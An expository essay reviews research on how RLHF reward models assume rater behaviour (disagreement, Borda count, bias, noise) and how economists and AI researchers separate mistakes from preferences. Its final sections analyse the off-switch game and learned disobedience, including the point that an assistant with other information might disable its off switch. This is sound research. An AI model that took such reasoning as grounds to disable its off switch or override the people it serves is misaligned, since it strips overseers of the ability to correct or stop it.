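The comparisons used to train language models usually record only which response a rater chose, so what a reward model learns from them depends on assumptions about raters. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard reward model design, in which developers replace a trained language model's output layer with one that produces a single score, then fit the scores to the comparisons using the Bradley-Terry model.

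The Bradley-Terry model gives each response one score, so it in effect assumes that all raters want the same thing. Raters may choose the worse response, with a probability that depends only on the gap in scores, whether they are comparing jokes or legal advice. The model also assumes no systematic error, so a mistake that most raters make counts as a preference. If 70 percent of raters choose a response, the only explanation under the model is that the response is better and the other 30 percent made random errors.

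### Why raters disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two sets of comparisons whose prompts came mainly from real users. In MultiPref, four raters compared the responses in each of 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored both responses in each of 12,000 pairs. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

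The researchers then read a sample of these pairs and recorded what seemed to cause each disagreement. A pair could have several causes, and these were the most common:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
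| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than rater error. Their evidence better supports the weaker claim that raters mostly disagree about things people can reasonably differ on. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the text of the responses, so the table doesn't separate raters who want more detail from raters who mistake length for quality.

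Reward models handle these disagreements badly. Developers often keep only the majority choice for each pair, so a 3–1 split looks the same as a unanimous vote. When Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model this way on MultiPref, it was overconfident even on pairs that most raters had called a tie, giving its favored response an average probability of .66.

Training on every rater's label should help, because a model then fits the labels best by giving a smaller score gap to pairs that split the raters. The researchers tested whether models gave smaller gaps to pairs on which raters strongly disagreed than to other pairs. The Bradley-Terry models did so 44 to 49 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance, and training on every label made little difference.

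A reward model did better by giving each response a range of scores instead of one. It recognized strong disagreement 62 percent of the time on MultiPref and 58 percent on HelpSteer2, and it predicted individual raters' choices as accurately as the single-score models. So the text of the responses contains some information about whether people will disagree, which the single-score models did not use.

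### How one score combines different preferences

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what a single score represents when raters want different things. The paper uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. This may be who the rater is, which instructions they followed, or a random error of judgment. The result therefore applies whether choices vary because of taste or mistakes.

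They prove that if all pairs are equally common in the data, Bradley-Terry scores rank responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks options by their average share of wins against the others. When the scores fit as well as possible, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, since otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. A higher score always means more predicted wins against the same set of responses (counting a comparison with itself as half a win), so responses with more actual wins must have higher scores.

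Borda count can disagree with average utility. Suppose a chatbot can suggest three recipes to two groups of users, and everyone always picks the recipe they like more:

| Recipe | Utility for 60% of users | Utility for 40% of users | Average utility | Share of comparisons won | Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% | 1.24 |
| Pasta | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | 70% | 1.55 |
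| Plain rice | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% | 0 |

Curry has the highest average utility, and 60 percent of users prefer it to each of the other recipes. But pasta gets the highest score, because all users prefer it to plain rice, while only 60 percent prefer curry to plain rice. The fitted scores imply that 42 percent of users would choose curry over pasta, but 60 percent actually do. If nobody had compared anything with plain rice, curry would have scored higher than pasta.

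The scores do rank responses by average utility if hidden context shifts each response's utility by an independent random amount drawn from the same well-behaved distribution. The simplest version of Thurstone's model, with equal and independent normal noise, meets this condition. The recipe example violates it because opinions about curry vary far more than opinions about rice.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons. In their example, a chatbot gives advice about college admissions, and most of its users have high incomes. Suppose 80 percent of users would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, while the other 20 percent badly need the information. If everyone picks the response they prefer, the comparisons split 80/20. They would split the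 same way if the 20 percent cared only slightly, so no one can tell from the data whether the chatbot should mention the grants.

In 2023 the researchers tested the effect of hidden context on feedback that Anthropic had published the year before. For half the comparisons, raters had chosen the more helpful response, and for the other half, the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both halves had no information about which instruction applied. The researchers gave each reward model pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response:

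| Training data | How often the harmful response scored higher | Agreement with raters about which response is more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52% | 73% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 4% | 50% |
| Both | 25% | 68% |
| Both, with a cautious score | 13% | 66% |

For the last row, they trained a model that gives each response a distribution of scores, then ranked responses by a score near the bottom of that distribution. A helpful but harmful response has some very low scores, so it ranks lower. The experiment shows that hidden context can distort a reward model trained on real feedback. But the hidden context here was a difference in raters' instructions, not their values, and the researchers did not train a chatbot on the scores.

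### What developers can recover if they know who chose what

Ali Shirali and co-authors prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that average utility cannot be recovered from anonymous comparisons even when raters choose noisily, as under the Boltzmann rule. To show how much rankings depend on which comparisons developers collect, they used responses to 1,519 Pew survey questions to estimate how much different groups liked each answer, then calculated the Borda ranking. Changing how often each answer appeared in the comparisons, which does not affect average utility, could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136.

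If developers have a label from every type of user for each pair, they can recover average utility by using only the pairs on which all the types agree. Suppose one type prefers A by 4 units and another, equally common type prefers B by 1, so A is better by 1.5 units on average. If both types are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, A gets 63 percent of the pooled choices, which implies a gap of only about .5. But both types choose A with probability .98 × .27, or about .26, and both choose B with probability .018 × .73, or about .013. The ratio of these probabilities is about 20, or e³. The exponent is the sum of the two types' preferences for A, 4 − 1 = 3, and dividing it by the number of types gives the correct average of 1.5.

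This method can waste a lot of data, because the types may rarely all agree. The paper proves that with more than three types, a method that trains a language model directly on such labels can recover the best policy only if it ignores every pair on which the types disagree. Developers could instead fit a separate reward model for each type and average the scores, but they would have to train and store several models.

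In a test with simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length responses, a reward model trained with the agreement-based method correctly ranked 93.9 percent of pairs by average utility, up from 89.6 percent without it. The method assumes that β is the same for every type of user. If β varied, the method would give too much weight to the more careful users.

### How much average utility can be lost

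In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how far a trained model can fall short of the best possible average utility. They put each user's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that all users are Boltzmann-rational with the same β. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

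Suppose β = 5 and there are many possible responses. One of them, A, has utility 1 for 20 percent of users and 0 for the rest. Every other response has utility 0 for those 20 percent and .1 for everyone else. A's average utility is .20, and each of the others averages .08. When people compare A with another response, the 20 percent choose A about 99 percent of the time and the rest choose it about 38 percent of the time. A's overall share is .2 × .99 + .8 × .38, or about one half. Comparisons between any two of the other responses also split evenly, so a method that uses one comparison from each user can't identify A. It will probably pick one of the others and achieve only 40 percent of the best average utility.

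The information is lost because choice probabilities flatten out as gaps grow. A gap of 1 is ten times as large as a gap of .1, but it moves a user's choice probability only about four times as far from one half. Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 for β = 5 and about 5 for β = 10.

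Ordinary reward models can do worse than this. If developers are free to pick the response with the highest score, the distortion can be as large as β when β is large, but never more than the square of the formula above. In practice, developers also limit how far training can move a language model from its original behavior, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β.

This can happen when most comparisons involve a popular response C that the original model almost never gives. The scores for A and B then depend mainly on how often each beats C. B may beat C slightly more often than A does because a tiny minority love B, even though most people prefer A to B and A has much higher average utility. Since the limit prevents the model from giving C often, training makes it give B.

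*Nash learning from human feedback* avoids this problem by not using scores. It looks for a mix of responses that people would choose at least half the time, on average, over any other mix within the limit. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the formula above, so no method can guarantee lower distortion from one comparison per user. All these results describe worst cases. The example with C requires comparing responses that differ greatly from what the original model would say, and it is an open question whether reward models can do as badly when the compared responses come from that model.

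### Mistakes that many raters make

Developers cannot use disagreement between raters to detect a mistake that every rater makes. If all raters favored responses that agreed with the user's opinions, their labels could be unanimous, and the reward model would learn to give such responses higher scores.

Length is a less clear-cut case. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that raters tend to favor longer responses overall, but they also found that length was the most common cause of disagreement. Both can be true if most raters prefer longer responses and a minority prefer shorter ones. Some training methods already correct for length, which helps only if the preference for length is a mistake. SimPO, for example, divides the logarithm of a response's probability by its length to counteract a bias toward long responses (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*).

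Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to correct many biases at once by giving each label its own β. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the chosen response reflects a cognitive bias. The label's rationality parameter is then

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k·(θ − D))),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls.

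With θ = .5 and k = 10, a label with D = .2 gets a β of .95, and a label with D = .9 gets a β of .018. Suppose three raters choose a biased answer, with D = .9, and one chooses the correct answer, with D = .2. The biased answer scores higher by ln 3, or about 1.1, if β = 1 for every label. With the adjusted values, the correct answer scores higher by about 3.7, because the three labels with D = .9 have almost no influence.

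Horter and colleagues tested this on about 29,000 questions designed to trigger known biases, such as anchoring. Their simulated raters chose the biased answer in a fixed share of comparisons. Before training, the language model answered correctly 42 percent of the time.

| Share of labels favoring the biased answer | Correct answers after training with β = 1 | Correct answers after training with adjusted β |
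|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 48% | 83% |
| 3 in 4 | 2% | 68% |
| 5 in 6 | 2% | 54% |

The improvement depended on how accurately the judge identified each bias. Where the judge was right more than 85 percent of the time, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points compared with β = 1. For the four biases where it was right less than 55 percent of the time, accuracy rose by at most 1 point. The researchers also calibrated the judge with 20 labeled examples of each bias, reversing its verdicts on biases where it was usually wrong. The method therefore needs some outside information about which answers are biased.

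A low β reduces a label's influence but doesn't change which answer it favors. If every rater chose the biased answer, the reward model would still learn to prefer it. The questions also had known correct answers. To apply the method to a preference for longer responses, the judge would have to decide whether that preference is a mistake.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Some methods remove bad labels without a judge by looking for labels that contradict what the reward model has learned from the rest of the data. This works well when errors are random. If 20 percent of labels are wrong at random, about 80 percent of the labels on any kind of comparison are right, and the wrong ones stand out. But if the wrong labels all come from one kind of comparison, such as pairs that differ in length, there may be no correct labels of that kind to contradict them.

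Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with simulated robots that learned to walk or run from comparisons of short movements. The researchers reversed 10 to 40 percent of the labels, either at random or according to features of the movements, and used a filtering method designed for random errors. When 10 percent of the labels were reversed, the robots did worse with feature-dependent errors than with random ones in 83 percent of the tests.

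The results were more mixed when more labels were wrong. In one running task with 30 percent of labels wrong, the average reward was 473 with random errors but 182 when the errors fell on pairs with nearly equal predicted rewards. In a walking task with 40 percent wrong, the average was 120 with random errors and 360 when the errors fell on similar movements. Results also varied considerably between runs. So patterned errors are often harder to filter out, but some do less damage than random errors.

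In an extreme case of this, researchers used a small vision-language model as the rater in a pole-balancing task. The model chose the wrong image 46 percent of the time, yet the system still learned to balance the pole fairly well. With the same share of random errors, the system failed completely. Most of the model's errors involved nearly identical images, where a wrong label matters little. The share of wrong labels is therefore a poor measure of how much they harm learning.

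### What raters expect of the system they train

A rater can also know exactly what they want and still give a harmful label because they misjudge the system's abilities. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer road. Suppose the safe road is worth 0, and the cliff road is worth 10 if the car drives well and −10 if it doesn't. A rater who expects the car to drive well nine times in ten values the cliff road at 9 − 1 = 8 and prefers it. If the trained car drives well only three times in ten, the cliff road is worth 3 − 7 = −4, and training on the rater's label makes the car worse.

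Ideally, raters would judge each action by how well the system will perform after training, which they can't easily know. Dandekar and colleagues prove that in a simplified setting, misjudging the value of one action by δ lowers the trained system's performance by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount rate. With γ = .9, a misjudgment of 2 units could lower performance by up to 20. In their simulations, raters who assumed the system would act perfectly often produced worse results than raters with more realistic expectations.

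They also ran a study with human raters and found that simple prompts about the system's abilities changed the raters' beliefs and had a statistically significant effect on their labels. A reward model that leaves out these beliefs would treat the new labels as a change in what people want.

Raters may also give the labels they think will teach the system best. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, cite studies in which people sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach a norm to a system they believed would learn from their answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out a related incentive under Borda count, where voters can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences.

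### Training people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people choose so that their choices would fit the model better, whereas most researchers respond to a misspecified model by improving it. Raters compared short clips of a driving game in which each move costs 1 point, each coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50.

Suppose that in one clip the car makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, for a total of −1. In another, it makes three moves straight toward the goal, for a total of −3. The usual model for such tasks applies the Boltzmann rule to these totals, so it predicts that raters will choose the first clip 88 percent of the time. But the first car ends up six moves farther from the goal, which makes it 4 points worse off overall. A model based on *regret*, here the points lost compared with the best possible play, predicts that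 raters will choose the second clip 98 percent of the time. If raters judge by regret and the learner assumes they judge by totals, it will infer that they dislike coins.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people follow one model or the other in three ways:

| Method | Effect |
|---|---|
| Show raters each clip's total or regret | Choices closely followed either model |
| Train raters to use one of the models | Choices closely followed either model in the same game, but in a new game raters did not follow one of the models, perhaps because they were tired |
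| Change only the wording of the question | A smaller effect, significant only for some models and settings |

Showing raters the numbers is impractical outside an experiment, because the developers would already have to know the reward function. Training raters can work without that knowledge, but labels that fit the model more closely aren't more useful in every respect. A rater who learns to judge clips by their totals will ignore where the car is heading, even though they care whether it reaches the goal. The learner then has to infer from other comparisons that the rater cares about this.

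The two models make the same predictions for ordinary chatbot training, where raters compare single responses. The difference will matter more if developers ask raters to compare long conversations or long stretches of work by AI agents.

### Which assumptions current systems inherit

Raheja and Pochhi list standard reward-model training, direct preference optimization and SimPO as methods based on the Bradley-Terry model. Direct preference optimization calculates the scores from the language model's own probabilities, so it makes the same assumptions about raters as standard reward-model training. Some alternatives make different assumptions. Kahneman-Tversky optimization learns from separate "good" and "bad" labels and treats gains and losses differently, as people do in Kahneman and Tversky's theory of choice. Nash learning allows preferences to form cycles.

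Liu and colleagues also cover training that replaces human raters with rewards that a program can verify, such as whether a math answer is correct. These rewards don't require a model of how people choose, but they exist only for tasks with checkable results.

Developers can also replace human raters with a language model, but this may not remove the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that a language model judge picked a winner in 74 percent of the MultiPref pairs on which people disagreed and 73 percent of the pairs on which they agreed. When people disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply with a request or refuse, the judge favored the response that complied 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent of the time.

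The assumption that all raters share one utility function has the clearest measured consequences. Real raters often disagree, single-score reward models fail to detect this disagreement, and mixing two sets of instructions made a reward model more likely to favor harmful responses. The evidence about the other assumptions is less direct. Human raters' labels change with their beliefs about a system, but the large losses from biased or patterned errors come from simulations in which researchers decided which labels were wrong. Those simulations show that such errors can ruin training, but they don't measure how much real raters' mistakes have affected the chatbots people use.

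## Who decides what counts as a mistake

Researchers who simulate biased raters can decide in advance which labels are wrong. An assistant that serves real people isn't told which of their choices are mistakes, even though its best action may depend on which ones are.

Take the person who picks A on 88 of 100 occasions. Suppose the right option is worth 1 unit on each occasion and the wrong one is worth nothing. The assistant can leave the choice to the person or always supply A. It can also arrange a careful side-by-side trial, at a cost of 2 units, and then always supply whichever option the person liked more. Over 100 occasions, the person can expect:

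| Why the person sometimes picks B | Leave the choice to them | Always supply A | Trial first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is always right, and they slip 12 times | 88 | 100 | 98 |
| Their taste changes, and B is right 12 times | 100 | 88 | 77 |
| One option is always right, but they don't yet know which | 65 | 70 | 98 |

In the last row, A has a 70 percent chance of being the right option, and the person's rough impression favors A 88 percent of the time, whether or not A is right. Leaving the choice to them is therefore worth .7 × 88 + .3 × 12 = 65. In the middle row, the trial does badly because it reveals only the person's taste that day.

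The choices are the same in every row, but the best action differs. An assistant that treats all the variation as changing taste will always leave the choice to the person, who then loses 12 units if they were slipping and 33 if they were still learning.

### Respecting choices unless the person was confused

One approach respects people's choices except where separate evidence shows they were confused. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) develop this approach in *Beyond Revealed Preference* without assuming that people have true preferences behind their choices. They say that a person *unambiguously chooses* x over y if they never pick y when x is available. An adviser who ranks options this way never has to overrule a choice.

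The ranking cannot form a cycle, however erratic the person is. If someone unambiguously chose x over y, y over z, and z over x, each option would be ruled out by another, and they could not pick anything from a menu of all three. People do pick something from such a menu, so the cycle is impossible.

This ranking places neither option above the other for the person who picks A 88 times, because they sometimes pick each option when the other is available. Under a strict reading, a single choice of B in a million would have the same effect. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their ranking approaches the standard one as departures from rational choice become small. But "small" here means every choice comes close to the best option, so a rare choice of something much worse doesn't qualify.

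Knowing more about the 12 occasions can help. Bernheim and Rangel distinguish features of the options from features of the choice situation, such as the order in which the options appear. They suggest testing whether a feature would stay the same if someone else chose on the person's behalf. A red car would still be red, but the moment at which the person chooses has no meaning independent of who is choosing. They count hunger as part of the outcome, so if the person picks B only when hungry, B can be better for that person when hungry and A at other times.

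If there is evidence that the person misunderstood the menu on the 12 occasions, Bernheim and Rangel would discard those choices, and the person would then unambiguously choose A. The evidence could be a dark room, a failed test of what the person knew, or a brain scan. Bernheim and Rangel call a choice a mistake if it was made in a situation with such evidence and conflicts with choices made in situations without it. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right.

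They treat addiction similarly, citing evidence that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward when the user sees cues associated with the drug. If this applies to smoking, an adviser could disregard a smoker's decision to accept a cigarette from an open pack and rely on decisions the smoker makes away from such cues.

Bernheim and Rangel object to following whatever a person usually chooses, because there are many ways to count how often someone chooses something, and the rare situation may be the one that produces good decisions. If a person picked A 88 times and B 12 times, but someone explained the options clearly only on the 12 occasions when the person picked B, the choices of A are the ones to doubt.

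Asking people which of their choices should count has a different problem, because their answer is also a choice and can depend on the situation in which they are asked. If a smoker refuses cigarettes in the morning and accepts them at night, asking in the morning may simply favor the refusal. In the experiments where people revised their choices, the revisions may likewise reflect the situation in which they were made.

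Bernheim and Rangel's approach is cautious but not neutral, because someone still has to decide that a dark room discredits a choice and a bad mood doesn't. That decision is a normative assumption in Armstrong's sense. When the evidence is thin, they suggest provisionally marking a situation as suspect and checking how much the conclusions depend on that marking.

### Inferring mistakes from a model of the person

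Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2008 to identify mistakes by making assumptions about people's goals and beliefs. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes their method, which infers a person's beliefs from bets for money by assuming that they prefer more money to less. If those beliefs don't match the real frequencies, the person has revealed a mistake, and the next step is to work out what they would have chosen with correct beliefs.

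In the earlier warranty example, bets might show that the person overestimates the chance of a break. Correcting that belief lowers the warranty's value to them from $60 to $15, so paying $40 for it was a mistake.

This method can identify a mistake even if the person makes it every time and shows no sign of confusion. But it works only if money is worth the same to the person whether or not the phone breaks, and it detects only false beliefs. If the person who picks B 12 times has no false beliefs, the method gives no reason to call those choices mistakes.

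Manzini and Mariotti argue that judgments about welfare need an explicit model of how the person chooses. For example, the shopper described earlier prefers brand A but buys brand B more often because they often overlook A. Going by the most frequent choice would favor B, and Bernheim and Rangel's ranking would not favor either brand. Manzini and Mariotti's model of overlooked options favors A, but the case for A is only as strong as the evidence that the shopper passes it over because they don't notice it, not because they don't want it.

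In 2001, Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed a model-based method for professionals who must decide on someone else's behalf. Suppose a doctor has an unconscious patient's answers to an earlier survey on medical risks. The answers suggest that the patient treats a 1 percent risk of death as if it were 5 percent. An operation with that risk is worth 3 units to the patient if it succeeds, and death would cost them 100. With the patient's own weights, the operation is worth .95 × 3 − .05 × 100, or about −2, so they would refuse it. The method replaces the distorted weight with the real probability, which gives .99 × 3 − .01 × 100, or about 2, so the doctor operates.

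### Whether there is a true preference to find

Infante and colleagues object that the patient may not have made an error. People in such surveys are told that the risk is 1 percent and would say so if asked. Expected utility approximates people's choices fairly well, but this doesn't show that people reason by calculating it and get the probabilities wrong.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) use the term *preference purification* for removing the errors from people's choices to find the preferences underneath. They think this approach treats each person as if a rational agent were trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and they see no general reason to believe that an inner agent with consistent preferences exists.

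One of their examples is a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler. Students who had just received a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Having owned a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

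Infante and colleagues also imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently, and SuperReasoner, a version of Joe with perfect attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give and how much healthier the fruit would be. But perhaps nothing determines how much pleasure is worth how much health. SuperReasoner could then take whichever food is more prominent without breaking any rule of reasoning, and Joe's similar choices would not be errors either.

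Their argument doesn't apply to every mistake. They accept that a household makes a mistake when it pays more than necessary for identical electricity, because price ranks the offers objectively. The 12 choices of B might be mistakes of this kind if, say, B were the same product at a higher price.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can sometimes identify what matters to Joe without imagining an inner agent. Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, so he seems to care more about health than about sweets. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answer in *'On the Econ within'* that Joe's regrets may depend on context. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but in the cafeteria he might equally regret having brought too little money to buy it. We would have to assume that he judges better in front of the mirror to say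 that his regret there reflects what he really wants.

Their answer is convincing if Joe's judgments are split between the two settings. It is weaker if he regrets the cake almost everywhere, including when he is hungry and has plenty of money. That pattern would not prove that he has a hidden ranking, but an adviser would have good reason to give it more weight than a cafeteria's layout.

Hausman also suggests measuring preferences in settings that don't bias the answer. But in preference reversals, choosing and pricing give conflicting answers, and neither task is obviously the biased one.

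*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification in another way. It distinguishes rational reasoning from rational structure, which is how well a person's attitudes fit together. An adviser could look for a coherent set of preferences without claiming that any process inside the person would have produced it. This avoids assuming an inner agent, but more than one coherent set may fit. Joe could become consistent by always taking the fruit or always taking the cake.

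*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the disagreement to two principles. The first is that what is good for a person should not depend on context, and the second is that the person's own choices should determine what is good for them. No method can fully satisfy both when choices depend on context. In the mug example, the first principle requires overruling at least one of the prices, while the second allows both to be accepted.

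Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest aim, *regularization*. A professional who has to act on a person's inconsistent answers can tidy them into a usable model without claiming to have found what the person really wants. Economists do something similar when a model requires everyone to have one home address and some people have two or none. In *Reply to Hausman*, Thoma (2023) likewise argues that preferences fitted to choices need not match anything in the person's mind. If a value learner's scores are only a summary of this kind, a choice isn't a mistake just because it departs from them.

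### How much rationality any interpretation needs

Donald Davidson, who studied inconsistent choices with Marschak in the 1950s, later argued that we can't attribute beliefs and desires to someone without assuming that they are fairly rational. If someone carries an umbrella, we can infer that they expect rain only if we assume they want to stay dry, and that they want to stay dry only if we assume they expect rain. To infer either, we have to assume that most of the person's beliefs are true and that their actions mostly make sense given what they believe and want. If too little of their behavior made sense, we would have no reason to attribute beliefs or desires to them.

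This argument counts against reversed explanations, in which a person wants the opposite of everything they pursue. Armstrong and Mindermann could not rule these out by appealing to simplicity. The argument also supports the usual practice of making β positive. In Armstrong's terms, Davidson's principle is a normative assumption, but anyone who attributes wants to people needs something like it.

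Davidson's principle doesn't settle which particular choices are mistakes. A person can be rational enough to interpret and still make a mistake 12 times in 100, or have tastes that change 12 times in 100. The principle also doesn't conflict with Infante and colleagues, because it requires a good deal of consistency but not a complete ranking that is the same in every context.

### When an assistant should defer

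An assistant that can't tell whether someone's choice would be a mistake must still decide whether to let them choose. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyze a simple version of this decision. The assistant has an action ready but doesn't know its value to the person, U. It can act at once, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer, which means proposing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the assistant off. If π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U, the gain from deferring is

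E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E means the average over what the assistant believes about U.

Suppose U is equally likely to be 4 or −2, so acting at once is worth 1 on average. A person who never errs allows the action only when it is good, so deferring is worth .5 × 4 = 2. If the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, they make occasional errors and deferring is worth 1.85. With β = .1, deferring is worth only .75, so the assistant does better by acting at once.

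Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a person who never errs is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the action might be either good or bad. If the assistant is certain of U, it has nothing to learn from the person, so any chance of an error is a reason not to defer. When the assistant's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from deferring is

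σ² × (average slope of π) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the assistant's best guess).

The first term is large when the assistant is very uncertain and the person's decision responds strongly to U. The second term is what the assistant would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. In the paper's example, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what to do and the toddler's decisions are nearly random, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

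Treating a person's errors as preferences can reverse the assistant's decision. Suppose the assistant is about to supply A to a person who picks A over B 88 percent of the time. If it defers to the person, they can take B instead, which we count as worth 0. If the 12 percent of choices that go to B are slips, A is always worth 2. If they reflect changing taste, A is worth 2 on 88 percent of occasions and −2 on the rest.

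| Explanation | Value of supplying A at once | Value of deferring | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 2.00 | .88 × 2 = 1.76 | −.24 |
| Changing taste | .88 × 2 − .12 × 2 = 1.52 | .88 × 2 = 1.76 | +.24 |

If the assistant assigns probability p to the explanation that the person's taste changes, the average gain from deferring is .24p − .24(1 − p), so it should defer when p is above one half. Observing more choices between A and B can't change p, because both explanations predict the same frequencies, so p has to come from other evidence or from the designer. A designer in effect sets p to 1 by using a random utility model and treating every utility drawn as a real want, or to 0 by using the Boltzmann rule and treating the random terms as errors.

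The frequencies also don't show how much the choice matters on the 12 occasions. If changing taste makes B better by 10 units on those occasions, supplying A at once is worth only 1.76 − 1.20 = .56. Deferring gains 1.20 if taste explains the choices and still loses .24 if slips do, so the assistant should now defer if p is above one sixth.

A designer who wants an assistant to accept correction might prefer that it treat a person's errors as preferences, because it would then never have a reason to overrule the person. But it would also obey even a toddler and leave every mistake uncorrected.

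Making the assistant more uncertain than the evidence justifies also encourages it to defer. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, however, the assistant was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. They also assume that the person's decision is the only new information the assistant can get. An assistant with another source of information might do better to disable the off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

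*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions of a bell curve and Boltzmann errors, and proves that the assistant's best decision depends on only five summary statistics. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that the 2017 paper unrealistically models an irrational person as someone who minimizes their own utility.

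### Learning when to disobey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies an assistant that can disobey the series of orders it receives. The assistant assumes that the person gives orders by the Boltzmann rule, estimates how much they care about each feature of the options, and does what is best under that estimate. If its model is correct, an ideal Bayesian assistant does at least as well on average as one that follows every order, and does better if the person ever errs. As the assistant learns more, it comes to obey only the orders that are best for the person. People who err more gain more from such an assistant in the long run, although it takes longer to learn from them.

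These results assume that what the person cares about stays fixed. If the 12 orders for B reflect changing taste, an assistant that has learned to expect A will refuse B every time the person really wants it.

An assistant can also mistake a preference for an error because its model omits something the person cares about. Suppose three routes cost $10, $20 and $30 and take 10, 20 and 30 minutes. No weights on price and time make the middle route the single best, because whenever it beats one of the other routes, the remaining route beats it. If a person orders the middle route because it runs beside a lake, an assistant that considers only price and time will disobey.

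In simulations by Milli and colleagues, assistants whose models were missing features disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than if they had followed every order. Assistants whose models had extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than with the correct model, and still did better than if they had followed every order. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

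The assistant can also check its model. If it always adopts the weights that best fit the orders so far, it should obey almost any first order, because some set of weights usually makes that order the best one. Milli and colleagues had the assistant obey its first ten orders and calculate, for each, whether it would have obeyed that order as its first. If it would often have disobeyed, its model was probably missing something, so it kept obeying. This improved the results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

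This kind of assistant also takes the same actions whatever value of β it assumes, because a wrong β only rescales its estimates. The ideal Bayesian assistant's actions can depend on the assumed β, because β determines how far each order moves it from its initial beliefs.

### When the person cannot compare the options

The person may pick B 12 times because they have to pick something and can't say which option is better. The 12 choices are then neither slips nor changes of taste. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who has to choose between options they can't compare will look error-prone to an assistant, because they may choose differently when offered the same options again.

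Benavoli and colleagues also prove that an assistant will always stay under the supervision of a fully rational person, but will stay under the supervision of an error-prone person only if it represents its own uncertainty about what that person wants. Forcing people to choose between options they don't rank can therefore make an assistant less willing to defer to them on those choices. In the earlier calculation, an assistant that treated the 12 choices as slips would calculate a loss of .24 from deferring, although the person would not consider themselves worse off with B.

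Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the assistant's model must allow for pairs that a person can't rank. This fits Infante and colleagues' account of SuperReasoner, who reasons perfectly but still doesn't rank cake against fruit. Letting raters abstain from ranking a pair would be a first step.

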